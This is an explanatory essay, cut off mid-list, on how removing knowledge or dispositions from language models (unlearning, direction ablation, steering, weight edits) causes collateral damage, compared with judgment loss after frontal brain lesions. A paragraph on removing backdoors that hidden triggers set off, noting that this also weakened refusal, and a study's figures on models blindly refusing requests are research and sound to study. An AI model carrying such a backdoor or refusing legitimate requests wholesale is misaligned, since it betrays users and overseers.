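# Collateral damage from removing capabilities or dispositions from AI models

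## What it means to remove something from a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts how it continues. A removal is a deliberate change to a finished model, by developers or users, that is meant to delete one thing and leave the rest intact. The target may be knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or a habit, such as refusing certain requests. Collateral damage is any loss or change outside the target that the removal did not require. For example, a model that loses its knowledge of bioweapons may also lose some harmless school biology.

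### Weights, activations and directions

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these probabilities with its weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the predictions, and the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

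The weights belong to layers, which the model runs one after another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through this process. The model first turns the token into a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" comes to represent a riverbank if "water" and "mud" appear shortly before it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

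The list of numbers at a given layer is the activation, and researchers call the running total that passes from layer to layer the residual stream. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in the activation at each, and the 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers with 16,384 numbers at each.

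A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds to a direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, an activation lies further along the line when the concept figures more strongly in the text. Early support came from models that assigned one vector to each word. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests a single direction for gender.

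Later experiments showed that changing a model's activations along such directions can change its behavior. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they held the activation along that direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

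The linear representation hypothesis has limits that matter for attempts to delete a concept by removing a direction. Lee and colleagues separate a strong form, on which models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak form, on which they represent some features that way. The strong form is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Researchers also tested two models and found no linear representation for pairs that seldom occur together in text, such as a company and its chief executive. The result can also depend on how the researcher frames the concept. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello, a linear test for black against white pieces was right only 62–75% of the time, while a test for "my" pieces against "your" pieces reached 99%. A researcher who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that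 the model had no linear representation of the board.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is knowledge or a skill that a model has, such as knowledge of how a virus replicates, and testers score it by whether the model's answers are right. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could respond in several ways. Hedging is a disposition, because a model with the right answer about viral replication can either state it flatly or begin with "I'm not certain, but".

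Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who use the word "propensity" for a disposition, put the difference mathematically. More of a capability never hurts. The chance of success on a task rises steadily with the model's ability θ relative to the task's difficulty b, following the S-shaped curve σ(a(θ − b)), where a sets the steepness. For a disposition they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

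P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ mark the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. If b₂ goes to infinity, more of the tendency never does harm, and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

Their illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so only moderate caution leads to the best bet, the 50% chance of $30. Deleting a disposition outright is therefore riskier than it sounds. A developer who finds a model too cautious wants less caution, but removing all of it may leave the model as far outside the suitable range as it was before.

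The evidence suggests that whether a model hedges is largely separate from whether its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models express doubt, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the errors carried no hedge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined hedging in models' activations. It averaged a model's activations on questions the model answered with much hedging, then subtracted the average for questions it answered with little. This "difference of means" is the standard method for finding a direction. Adding the direction to the activations made three different models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less.

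They then used the direction to make a model's hedging match its actual uncertainty, which they estimated from how much its answers varied across repeated samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average across three sets of questions. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. The disposition therefore changed a lot with little loss of measured knowledge, and some of that loss may be correct answers that the model now withheld.

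Refusal shows a similar gap. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, yet in 57.5% of cases their responses engaged with the reason that undermined the rule. The paper concludes that refusing is decoupled from the capacity to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

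### Unlearning, ablation and permanent edits

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour without retraining it from scratch. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which contains examples on which its behaviour should not change. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the common form of the training objective as L = L_f + λL_r. L_f rewards forgetting, L_r penalises changes on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The retain set can protect only the knowledge and behaviour that its examples cover.

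"Unlearning" also has a stricter sense. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for cases where the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model that never saw the forget set. They point out that much of the literature pursues something looser, such as making a model refuse or fail on certain questions, and that rephrasing a question often brings back the supposedly forgotten answer. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that try to erase knowledge from methods that only suppress its expression. AI safety researchers usually use the word in the looser sense, in work where the target is often a whole field of knowledge and nobody could list every training document that contributed to it.

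Ablation switches off a component of the network, or deletes a direction from the activations, while the model runs. For a direction r of length 1 and an activation x, the formula is

x' = x − (r·x)r

The dot product r·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, measures how far x lies along r. The formula subtracts that multiple of r from x. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r, since r·x' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

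In the same example, suppose that r stands for refusing, (0.8, −0.6) for a text being in French, and (1, 0) for caution. The French direction is perpendicular to r, so the activation's measurement along it stays at 1 after the deletion. The caution direction points partly the same way as r, so the measurement along it drops from 2 to 0.8, even though the deletion was meant to remove only refusing. In general, deleting r changes the measurement along another direction t by −(r·x)(r·t), which is zero for every text only if t and r are perpendicular.

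In real models, researchers usually delete the direction at every layer, because later layers can otherwise write it back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this to an 80-layer model and also deleted a random direction for comparison. Deleting the fitted direction removed most of the behaviour under study, while deleting the random one left the behaviour in place. But the random deletion still changed the wording of 42 out of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and 44 out of 50 in the other. Almost any intervention can therefore be expected to change a model's output somewhat, so a difference in wording is weak evidence of damage.

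Steering is similar to ablation, but it adds or subtracts a fixed amount of a direction, as Ji and colleagues did with hedging, whereas ablation removes however much of the direction is present. Neither method changes the weights, and whoever runs the model can turn either one off.

A permanent edit changes the model's weights. Each layer adds to the residual stream through weight matrices, and replacing such a matrix W with W − r(rᵀW) stops it from adding anything along the direction r. Editing every matrix that feeds the stream this way has the same effect as ablating r at every layer, except that the change is also present in every copy of the edited model.

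In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used edits like this to remove backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants through poisoned training data and that a hidden trigger sets off. They found that the backdoor direction overlapped substantially with the directions that govern refusal, so deleting it made the model more willing to produce harmful answers. They therefore edited only along the part of the backdoor direction perpendicular to four refusal directions, and corrected for any remaining drift.

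### Why people remove things, and why they expect a clean cut

Safety research most often focuses on removing hazardous knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) list cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the concerns in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A developer could instead filter the data before training, but that doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also notes that removing whole documents can discard good text.

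Privacy and copyright are also reasons to remove something from a model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people request that their personal data be erased, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is a set of identifiable records rather than a broad ability.

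Developers also want to remove unwanted traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", directions for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) that a developer can turn down without retraining. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports tests that delete a direction for giving in to the user.

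Some users want fewer refusals. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support, described refusals that misread their intentions, which some found insulting. They asked for a chance to explain themselves and a system better able to tell a plea for help from an attempt at abuse, which removing refusal altogether would not provide.

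All these groups need the rest of the model to stay intact, and the linear hypothesis gives them some reason for optimism. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a version of it in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Subtracting one vector leaves the others unchanged. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions.

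Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. This arrangement, called superposition, causes some interference between concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that, in practice, a direction researchers estimate from a limited set of examples may also pick up other things that happened to vary along with the target.

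Researchers most often use two measures to test whether a removal damaged the rest of the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of 4,157 questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper's stated goal is to lower accuracy on these questions while keeping performance steady on tests such as MMLU.

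Perplexity and MMLU mostly measure prediction and knowledge. Neither directly measures how well a model chooses among possible responses. Some patients with small frontal lobe lesions kept their intelligence, as measured by tests, but lost their judgment. Removing a capability or disposition from a model could conceivably impair its judgment too, without lowering its test scores.

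## What frontal brain damage does to judgment

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets. Tumours, burst blood vessels, strokes and head injuries can destroy it while sparing most of the rest of the brain. Since the 1970s, neurologists have described patients with this damage who do well on intelligence tests but run their lives badly.

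### Phineas Gage and patient EVR

The most famous case is that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, though it is also one of the worst documented. In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his skull. He survived and could soon walk and talk, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that he had become profane and showed "little deference for his fellows". Gage's memory was as good as ever, but he seemed to misjudge money and would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, read these remarks as signs that Gage had trouble with valuing things and with social norms.

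Almost everything known about the change in Gage comes from a few pages by Harlow, who published his main account in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. Nobody gave Gage a psychological test. Nobody examined his brain when he died either, so researchers have had to infer the damage from his skull, and they disagree about whether the rod injured both frontal lobes or only the left one. Gage later worked for several years as a stagecoach driver in Chile, which took planning and reliability, so he may have recovered much of what he lost. His case is weak evidence for anything more specific than a change of personality after a large frontal injury.

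Patient EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, is a much better case. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes him as prudent and responsible until, at 35, surgery for a brain tumour left him with vmPFC damage on both sides. Afterwards he scored at or above normal on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (planning, switching between tasks and holding back habitual responses).

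EVR fell out of work because he was unreliable and disorganised. Against the warnings of family and friends, he put all his savings into a home-building partnership with a former coworker whom the company had fired, and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon ended too, and he moved in with his parents. He also struggled with small decisions. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still not be able to choose. Because he deliberated so long over minor choices, a simple loss of caution doesn't describe him.

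Later groups of patients show a similar but less clear gap between test scores and everyday behavior. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six people with vmPFC damage on both sides. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, where 100 is the population average, and a neuropsychologist rated all six as moderately or severely impaired in their capacity for empathy and embarrassment. But three also scored outside the normal range on a standard test, two on general memory and one on executive function, so "intact intelligence" is a fair but approximate description of most of these patients.

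Standard tests set clear problems with right answers, but everyday problems are seldom like that, so psychologists tried more open-ended tasks. In one, three people with frontal damage had to complete a list of errands in a real shopping centre, and they worked inefficiently and broke the rules. Schneider and Koenigs describe other tasks in which vmPFC patients came up with fewer workable plans for saving money or finding an apartment than healthy people did.

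### The Iowa Gambling Task

The most influential of the new tests was a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced in 1994. A player draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins some money, and some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ. The table gives the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck, as set out in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*.

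| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from a bad deck (A or B) pay 10 × $100 = $1,000 and carry $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. Ten cards from a good deck (C or D) pay 10 × $50 = $500 and carry $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. At these rates, a player would lose $2,500 by drawing 100 cards from the bad decks and win $2,500 by drawing 100 from the good decks. The player therefore has to choose between a larger immediate reward and a better long-run result.

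The first study compared six vmPFC patients with 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to the good ones, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. The Iowa group called this preference "myopia for the future". In 1997 they repeated the game with ten healthy people and six patients and measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so tracks emotional arousal. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients didn't. In *Emotion-based learning*, Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) note that, according to the Iowa reports, some patients worked out which decks were bad, said so, and kept choosing them.

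The link to the vmPFC has held up fairly well. Gläscher and colleagues (2012) compared where 344 patients, 165 of them with frontal damage, had lesions with how they scored on the gambling task and on four tests of cognitive control. Low gambling scores were most strongly associated with vmPFC damage, while poor cognitive control was associated with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobes) and the anterior cingulate cortex. But several smaller studies have found that dorsolateral damage can also lower gambling scores, probably because the task requires executive function too.

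Researchers disagree more about what the patients' bad choices mean. The order of the cards matters here. Deck B wins $100 on each of its first eight cards, so a player who sticks with it is $800 ahead before the ninth card takes $1,250. Deck A is less generous, but its running total doesn't fall below zero until the tenth card. Players therefore learn to like both bad decks early on, and have to unlearn that preference to do well.

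Reversal learning means adjusting when an option that used to pay stops paying. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) tested whether a deficit in reversal learning explained the poor choices of patients with ventromedial prefrontal (vmPFC) damage. They reordered the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early. With no early preference for the bad decks to unlearn, vmPFC patients chose about as well as healthy people. Patients who cannot foresee consequences should have done badly in either order, so the result is strong evidence against "myopia for the future" as a general diagnosis.

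Other experiments support the narrower reading. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed lesion studies from 1990 to 2023 and found that vmPFC patients were fairly consistently impaired at reversal learning, with one exception. When each option always had the same result, the patients learned about as well as other people. In a related experiment, patients who had eaten their fill of a food kept choosing it, as though its value to them hadn't changed.

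### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio had a more ambitious explanation for EVR and the gambling results. His somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily) is roughly that people need gut feelings to decide well. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the wider field, gives a compact statement of it, and the argument can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a choice turns out well or badly, the outcome produces an emotional change in the body, such as a faster heartbeat.
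2. The vmPFC learns to associate that kind of situation with that kind of bodily change.
3. When a similar situation comes up, the vmPFC triggers the emotion again, either in the body itself or through an "as-if" shortcut within the brain. This marks some options as good or bad.
4. In complicated and uncertain decisions, people can't choose well by reasoning alone and depend on these markers.

Therefore, someone who loses the vmPFC will keep their knowledge and reasoning but choose badly when matters are complicated and uncertain.

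The conclusion fits EVR closely. The skin conductance results also seemed to support the premises. In the 1997 study, healthy players appeared to sweat before bad choices, and to choose well, when they could not yet explain the game. If so, something other than conscious knowledge must have guided them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged this point. The Iowa researchers had asked players two open questions, about what they knew of the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland used a detailed questionnaire and found that healthy players knew far more than the open questions had revealed. As Turnbull and colleagues summarise the results, after about 20 cards players could say which decks they liked, and by 50 cards most could correctly name the good ones. Players who chose well generally knew enough about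 the decks to do so deliberately.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and taken no skin conductance measurements. They also argued that the hypothesis doesn't require the markers to be unconscious. It concerns what happens between knowing something and acting on it, and Maia and McClelland's own players knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the most striking evidence for the hypothesis. If players already know which decks are good, their choices no longer show that bodily signals guided them.

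The remaining question is whether the knowledge or the signal comes first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin conductance throughout the game and asked players what they knew after every ten cards. Players began to show partial knowledge around the 20th card and did well overall, yet their skin conductance before a choice never differed between good and bad decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several further tests in a different game, whose payoffs changed over time, and none supported the hypothesis either.

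These studies weaken the third and fourth premises, at least for healthy people playing cards. Emotion may still have contributed to what went wrong in EVR, and skin conductance is a crude measure that could miss a marker, particularly one that uses the shortcut within the brain. But trouble with reversal learning explains the patients' card choices without involving bodily signals, and this explanation has better experimental support.

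### Moral dilemmas and unfair offers

Koenigs and colleagues asked whether the damage also changes moral judgment. They gave 50 short scenarios to their six vmPFC patients, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. After each scenario, participants were asked whether they would take the action described.

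The groups didn't differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. They also agreed on eight personal scenarios that healthy people found easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, which every patient rejected. In each of the 13 hard personal scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, the vmPFC patients endorsed the harmful act more often than either comparison group did. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged patients. If half of healthy people said yes to a dilemma, for example, about 82% of vmPFC patients would.

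Koenigs and colleagues attribute the pattern to a missing aversion rather than missing knowledge. The patients still knew the rules against harming people and the case for saving as many as possible, which is enough to settle easy scenarios. In hard ones, the rules conflict, and healthy people are swayed by an aversion to the act that the patients mostly lacked. Later studies complicated the distinction between personal and impersonal harm, since Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC patients endorsed sacrificing one person more often in both kinds of dilemma. The patients also judged other people's actions more by the outcome and less by the intention, so they saw less difference than usual between an accident and an attempted murder.

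The experiment shows a change in the patients' disposition, but not that their judgment is impaired. Plenty of moral philosophers would also push the man off the bridge, and agreeing with them isn't in itself a mistake. The evidence that something is wrong comes from elsewhere, such as the patients' lack of guilt and empathy in their own lives.

A bargaining experiment from the same year seems to point the opposite way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept $1 out of $10, but many people turn down such offers as unfair. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had vmPFC patients respond to 22 proposers, each splitting $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often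 than the comparison groups.

The patients therefore seemed coldly calculating in the dilemmas but hot-headed in the game. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) draws the same contrast. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that vmPFC damage dulls feelings of concern for others, which the dilemmas call on, and weakens control over anger at one's own treatment, which an insulting offer provokes. This explanation fits what families report, but it needs independent support because it predicts too little emotion in one task and too much in the other.

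In *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino tested this with seven vmPFC patients, six patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 14 healthy people. In the usual version of the game, where an offer is a number on a screen and the money comes later, the vmPFC patients again rejected unfair offers more often. In a second version, each offer came with an envelope containing the actual cash, and the vmPFC patients accepted unfair offers as often as healthy people did. If poorly controlled anger were the cause, they should have rejected just as many offers in this version, since the offers were equally unfair. The patients seem to have valued €2 in cash enough to outweigh the insult, but not a promised €2.

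Messimeris and colleagues cite a more recent study in which vmPFC patients were more willing than healthy people to accept unfair offers, the reverse of the original finding. The moral-dilemma result has been replicated and looks solid, but the ultimatum result depends on how the experimenter presents the money, and possibly on which patients take part.

### Betting and choosing after the damage

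*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where vmPFC damage may have improved people's decisions. Participants repeatedly chose between two colours, each with either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning, and bet money on each choice. The chances switched from time to time without warning. The best bet depended only on how likely the chosen colour was to win, but healthy people also tended to repeat the size of their previous bet, and they bet less when the colour they had turned down also looked good.

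Sixteen patients with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex showed less of both biases than 33 healthy people. A seventeenth patient, MJ, had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides, which is much rarer. He won £114, more than anybody else in the study, while healthy people won about £14 on average. He picked the winning colour about as often as they did, but won more because he bet high at the right moments.

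Outside the laboratory, MJ's judgment is poor in some ways. He can take over half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, he has lost his temper for up to an hour over very little, and acquaintances found him overfamiliar, though he held down his job for decades. The result comes from one man, and the 16 patients with one-sided damage had weaker biases than healthy people but won no more money (about £8 on average). Still, the result suggests that the vmPFC normally brings context into a decision, which helps when the context is relevant and hurts when it isn't.

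*Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury* (Studer, Manes and colleagues, 2013) used a different betting game. Participants saw a wheel with a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of winning and bet 10, 50 or 90 points. At 40%, a 90-point bet loses 18 points on average (0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90), while a 10-point bet loses only 2. Thirteen vmPFC patients bet more than 22 healthy people at these poor odds, and finished with an average of 1,123 points, compared with 1,311 for the healthy group. The groups didn't differ on separate tests of reasoning about probability that involved no bets. The patients seem to have understood the odds and bet too much anyway. This is one of the clearest cases of a changed disposition alongside an intact capability. The vmPFC may not be special here, because 13 patients with damage to the parietal lobe, towards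 the back of the brain, also earned less than healthy people.

Earlier studies found that vmPFC patients often choose in circles, taking A over B, B over C and then C over A, which raises the question of whether they have stable preferences at all. But circles can also arise by chance in someone who ranks A above B above C and sometimes wavers. If such a person follows the ranking 90% of the time in each pair, a set of three choices will form a circle 9% of the time. If they follow it 60% of the time, 24% of sets will form a circle. Counting circles therefore can't distinguish incoherent preferences from a stable ranking that the person follows inconsistently.

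Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, used a better test. They had 13 vmPFC patients, 10 patients with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people choose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles, with certain pairs coming up 15 times each. The repetitions gave them choice frequencies, which they compared with a model in which a person always follows some consistent ranking but may switch rankings between choices. For any three options, the model requires that

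P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Someone who has a 60% chance of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C scores 0.6 and passes easily. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C 10% of the time, scores 1.7 and fails.

None of the 13 patients significantly violated the model in any of the three categories (39 tests in all), while healthy people did in five of 60 tests. But the patients' choices were noisier. A model of their choices and reaction times estimated the variability at 0.12, compared with 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for the other frontal patients. So vmPFC patients do have preferences and act on them, but what they want shifts more from one moment to the next. That fits a man who drives from restaurant to restaurant. The vmPFC patients also chose in circles more often than healthy people (about 10% of the time against 6%), but so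 did the patients with other frontal damage (9%), so circular choices are not specific to vmPFC damage.

### Lobotomy

Surgeons who performed lobotomies damaged the frontal lobes on purpose, to remove a disposition, whereas Gage's injury was an accident and EVR's surgeons were trying to remove a tumour. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began the practice in 1935, when he had a surgeon destroy some of the white matter that connects the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. He hoped to relieve severe anxiety, agitation and obsessive thoughts. Walter Freeman and James Watts took up the operation in the United States the following year, and Moniz won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Surgeons lobotomised tens of thousands of people before antipsychotic drugs displaced the operation in the 1950s.

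The largest follow-up in Britain was a Ministry of Health survey of 10,365 patients who had a lobotomy in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. It classed 41% as recovered or greatly improved, 28% as slightly improved, 25% as unchanged and 2% as worse, while 4% had died from the operation. These figures overstate the benefit. The survey had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't have the operation, some of whom would have improved anyway, and hospitals often counted patients as improved because they were calmer and easier to manage.

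Doctors and relatives reported that many lobotomy patients became listless and tactless, with shallow feelings and little interest in the future, even when their intelligence test scores had barely changed. EVR showed a similar gap between test scores and everyday behavior, but lobotomy is much poorer evidence about any particular region because the cuts varied between patients and extended well beyond the vmPFC. Many of the patients also had schizophrenia, which can itself cause apathy.

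It is also hard to say how much of the apathy was collateral damage. A patient who stops worrying about the future may still care what happens, or may have stopped caring. The surgeons wanted only the first outcome, but on a hospital ward both look like relief from anxiety.

### Patient H.M. and selective loss

Brain damage doesn't always affect judgment so visibly. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of both medial temporal lobes, including most of each hippocampus, from Henry Molaison (H.M.), a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. His seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He forgot people he had just met and lost some memories from before the operation. But his IQ was 112 two years after surgery, compared with 104 before it. He could follow a conversation, and over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching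 his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

H.M. lost a capability, the ability to form lasting new memories, and the loss was severe and largely selective. His case makes capabilities look easier to remove cleanly than dispositions, partly because of what researchers studied. They spent decades testing his memory and less time on his judgment, and his amnesia gave him few opportunities to show poor judgment in everyday life. An examination of his brain after he died in 2008 also found a small, previously unknown lesion in the left frontal lobe.

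McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave other patients with hippocampal damage the kind of dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used. These patients approved less often than healthy people of sacrificing one person to save several, whereas patients with vmPFC damage approve more often. They also showed more emotional arousal than healthy people. Yet some other abilities that bear on judgment can survive memory loss. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that at least some people with profound amnesia still learn which options to prefer from the emotional results of their choices.

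### How much of the claim survives

Frontal brain injuries are seldom as precise as in the popular version of this history, where a small injury destroys a person's judgment and leaves everything else alone. Schneider and Koenigs point out that the "vmPFC" isn't a single structure with agreed borders, and that lesions cover overlapping but different areas in different patients. Messimeris and colleagues add that most patients in the studies they reviewed had damage on only one side, which the other side might compensate for, and that studies typically include about ten patients or fewer. With groups this small, two studies can disagree just because they recruited different people.

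The way studies recruit patients also makes the link between frontal injury and bad judgment look stronger than it is. Someone who recovers well from the injury is less likely to end up in a study of bad decisions. All seven of the vmPFC patients whom Moretti and colleagues tested had already shown impaired decision-making and a decline in social conduct. Such a sample can show what kind of trouble these patients have, but it is weak evidence of how often the injury causes trouble.

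Evidence from a different illness supports part of the claim. Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and its behavioural form often starts with changes in personality and conduct. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of patients with this form who performed normally on standard tests but chose badly in the later rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task. Their damage is progressive and widespread, so it can't show what a small lesion does. But these patients' results confirm that normal scores on standard tests don't rule out a serious problem with decisions.

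People with frontal brain damage can keep a normal IQ and lose much of their judgment, but the claim that their judgment is "broadly impaired" is harder to defend. Their most consistent difficulties are in updating what something is worth once it changes, responding to other people's interests, and weighing harm in moral dilemmas. Results on risk, patience and fairness are mixed, their preferences are unsteady but coherent, and in at least one task the damage may have helped. A few specific deficits could still harm many parts of a person's life. Someone who is slow to give up on an option that has gone bad will make the same mistake in a card game, a business partnership and a marriage, and it will look to his family as though he has lost his judgment altogether.

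## What can be inferred from a lesion, in brains and in models

In a dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* defines a single dissociation as one patient doing much better on one task than on another, and a double dissociation as two patients with opposite single dissociations. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Recognising faces | Naming tools |
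|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 96% | 97% |
| Anna | 45% | 94% |
| Ben | 93% | 40% |
| Carla | 90% | 70% |
| David | 30% | 50% |

Anna alone shows a single dissociation, and Anna and Ben together show a double dissociation. Carla outscores David on both tasks, but she does better with faces than with tools, while he does better with tools than with faces. This may look like another double dissociation, but both could have damage to the same system, with David's more severe, if mild damage mainly affects tools and severe damage mainly affects faces. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It can't explain Anna and Ben's results, because whichever of them had more damage to a shared system should do worse on both tasks.

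Bullinaria describes two patients with different reading problems. One, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. The other, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that the brain has one system for looking up known words and another for applying pronunciation rules.

### From a deficit to a function

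The usual inference is that if damage to part A impairs task X and spares task Y, then A is for X. It relies on at least five premises:

1. X is not simply harder than Y, or easier to disrupt.
2. The damage is confined to A, and did not cut connections between other parts.
3. The parts outside A still work as they did before.
4. The system has not reorganised itself by the time of the test.
5. If X fails without A and Y does not, then A's job is to do X.

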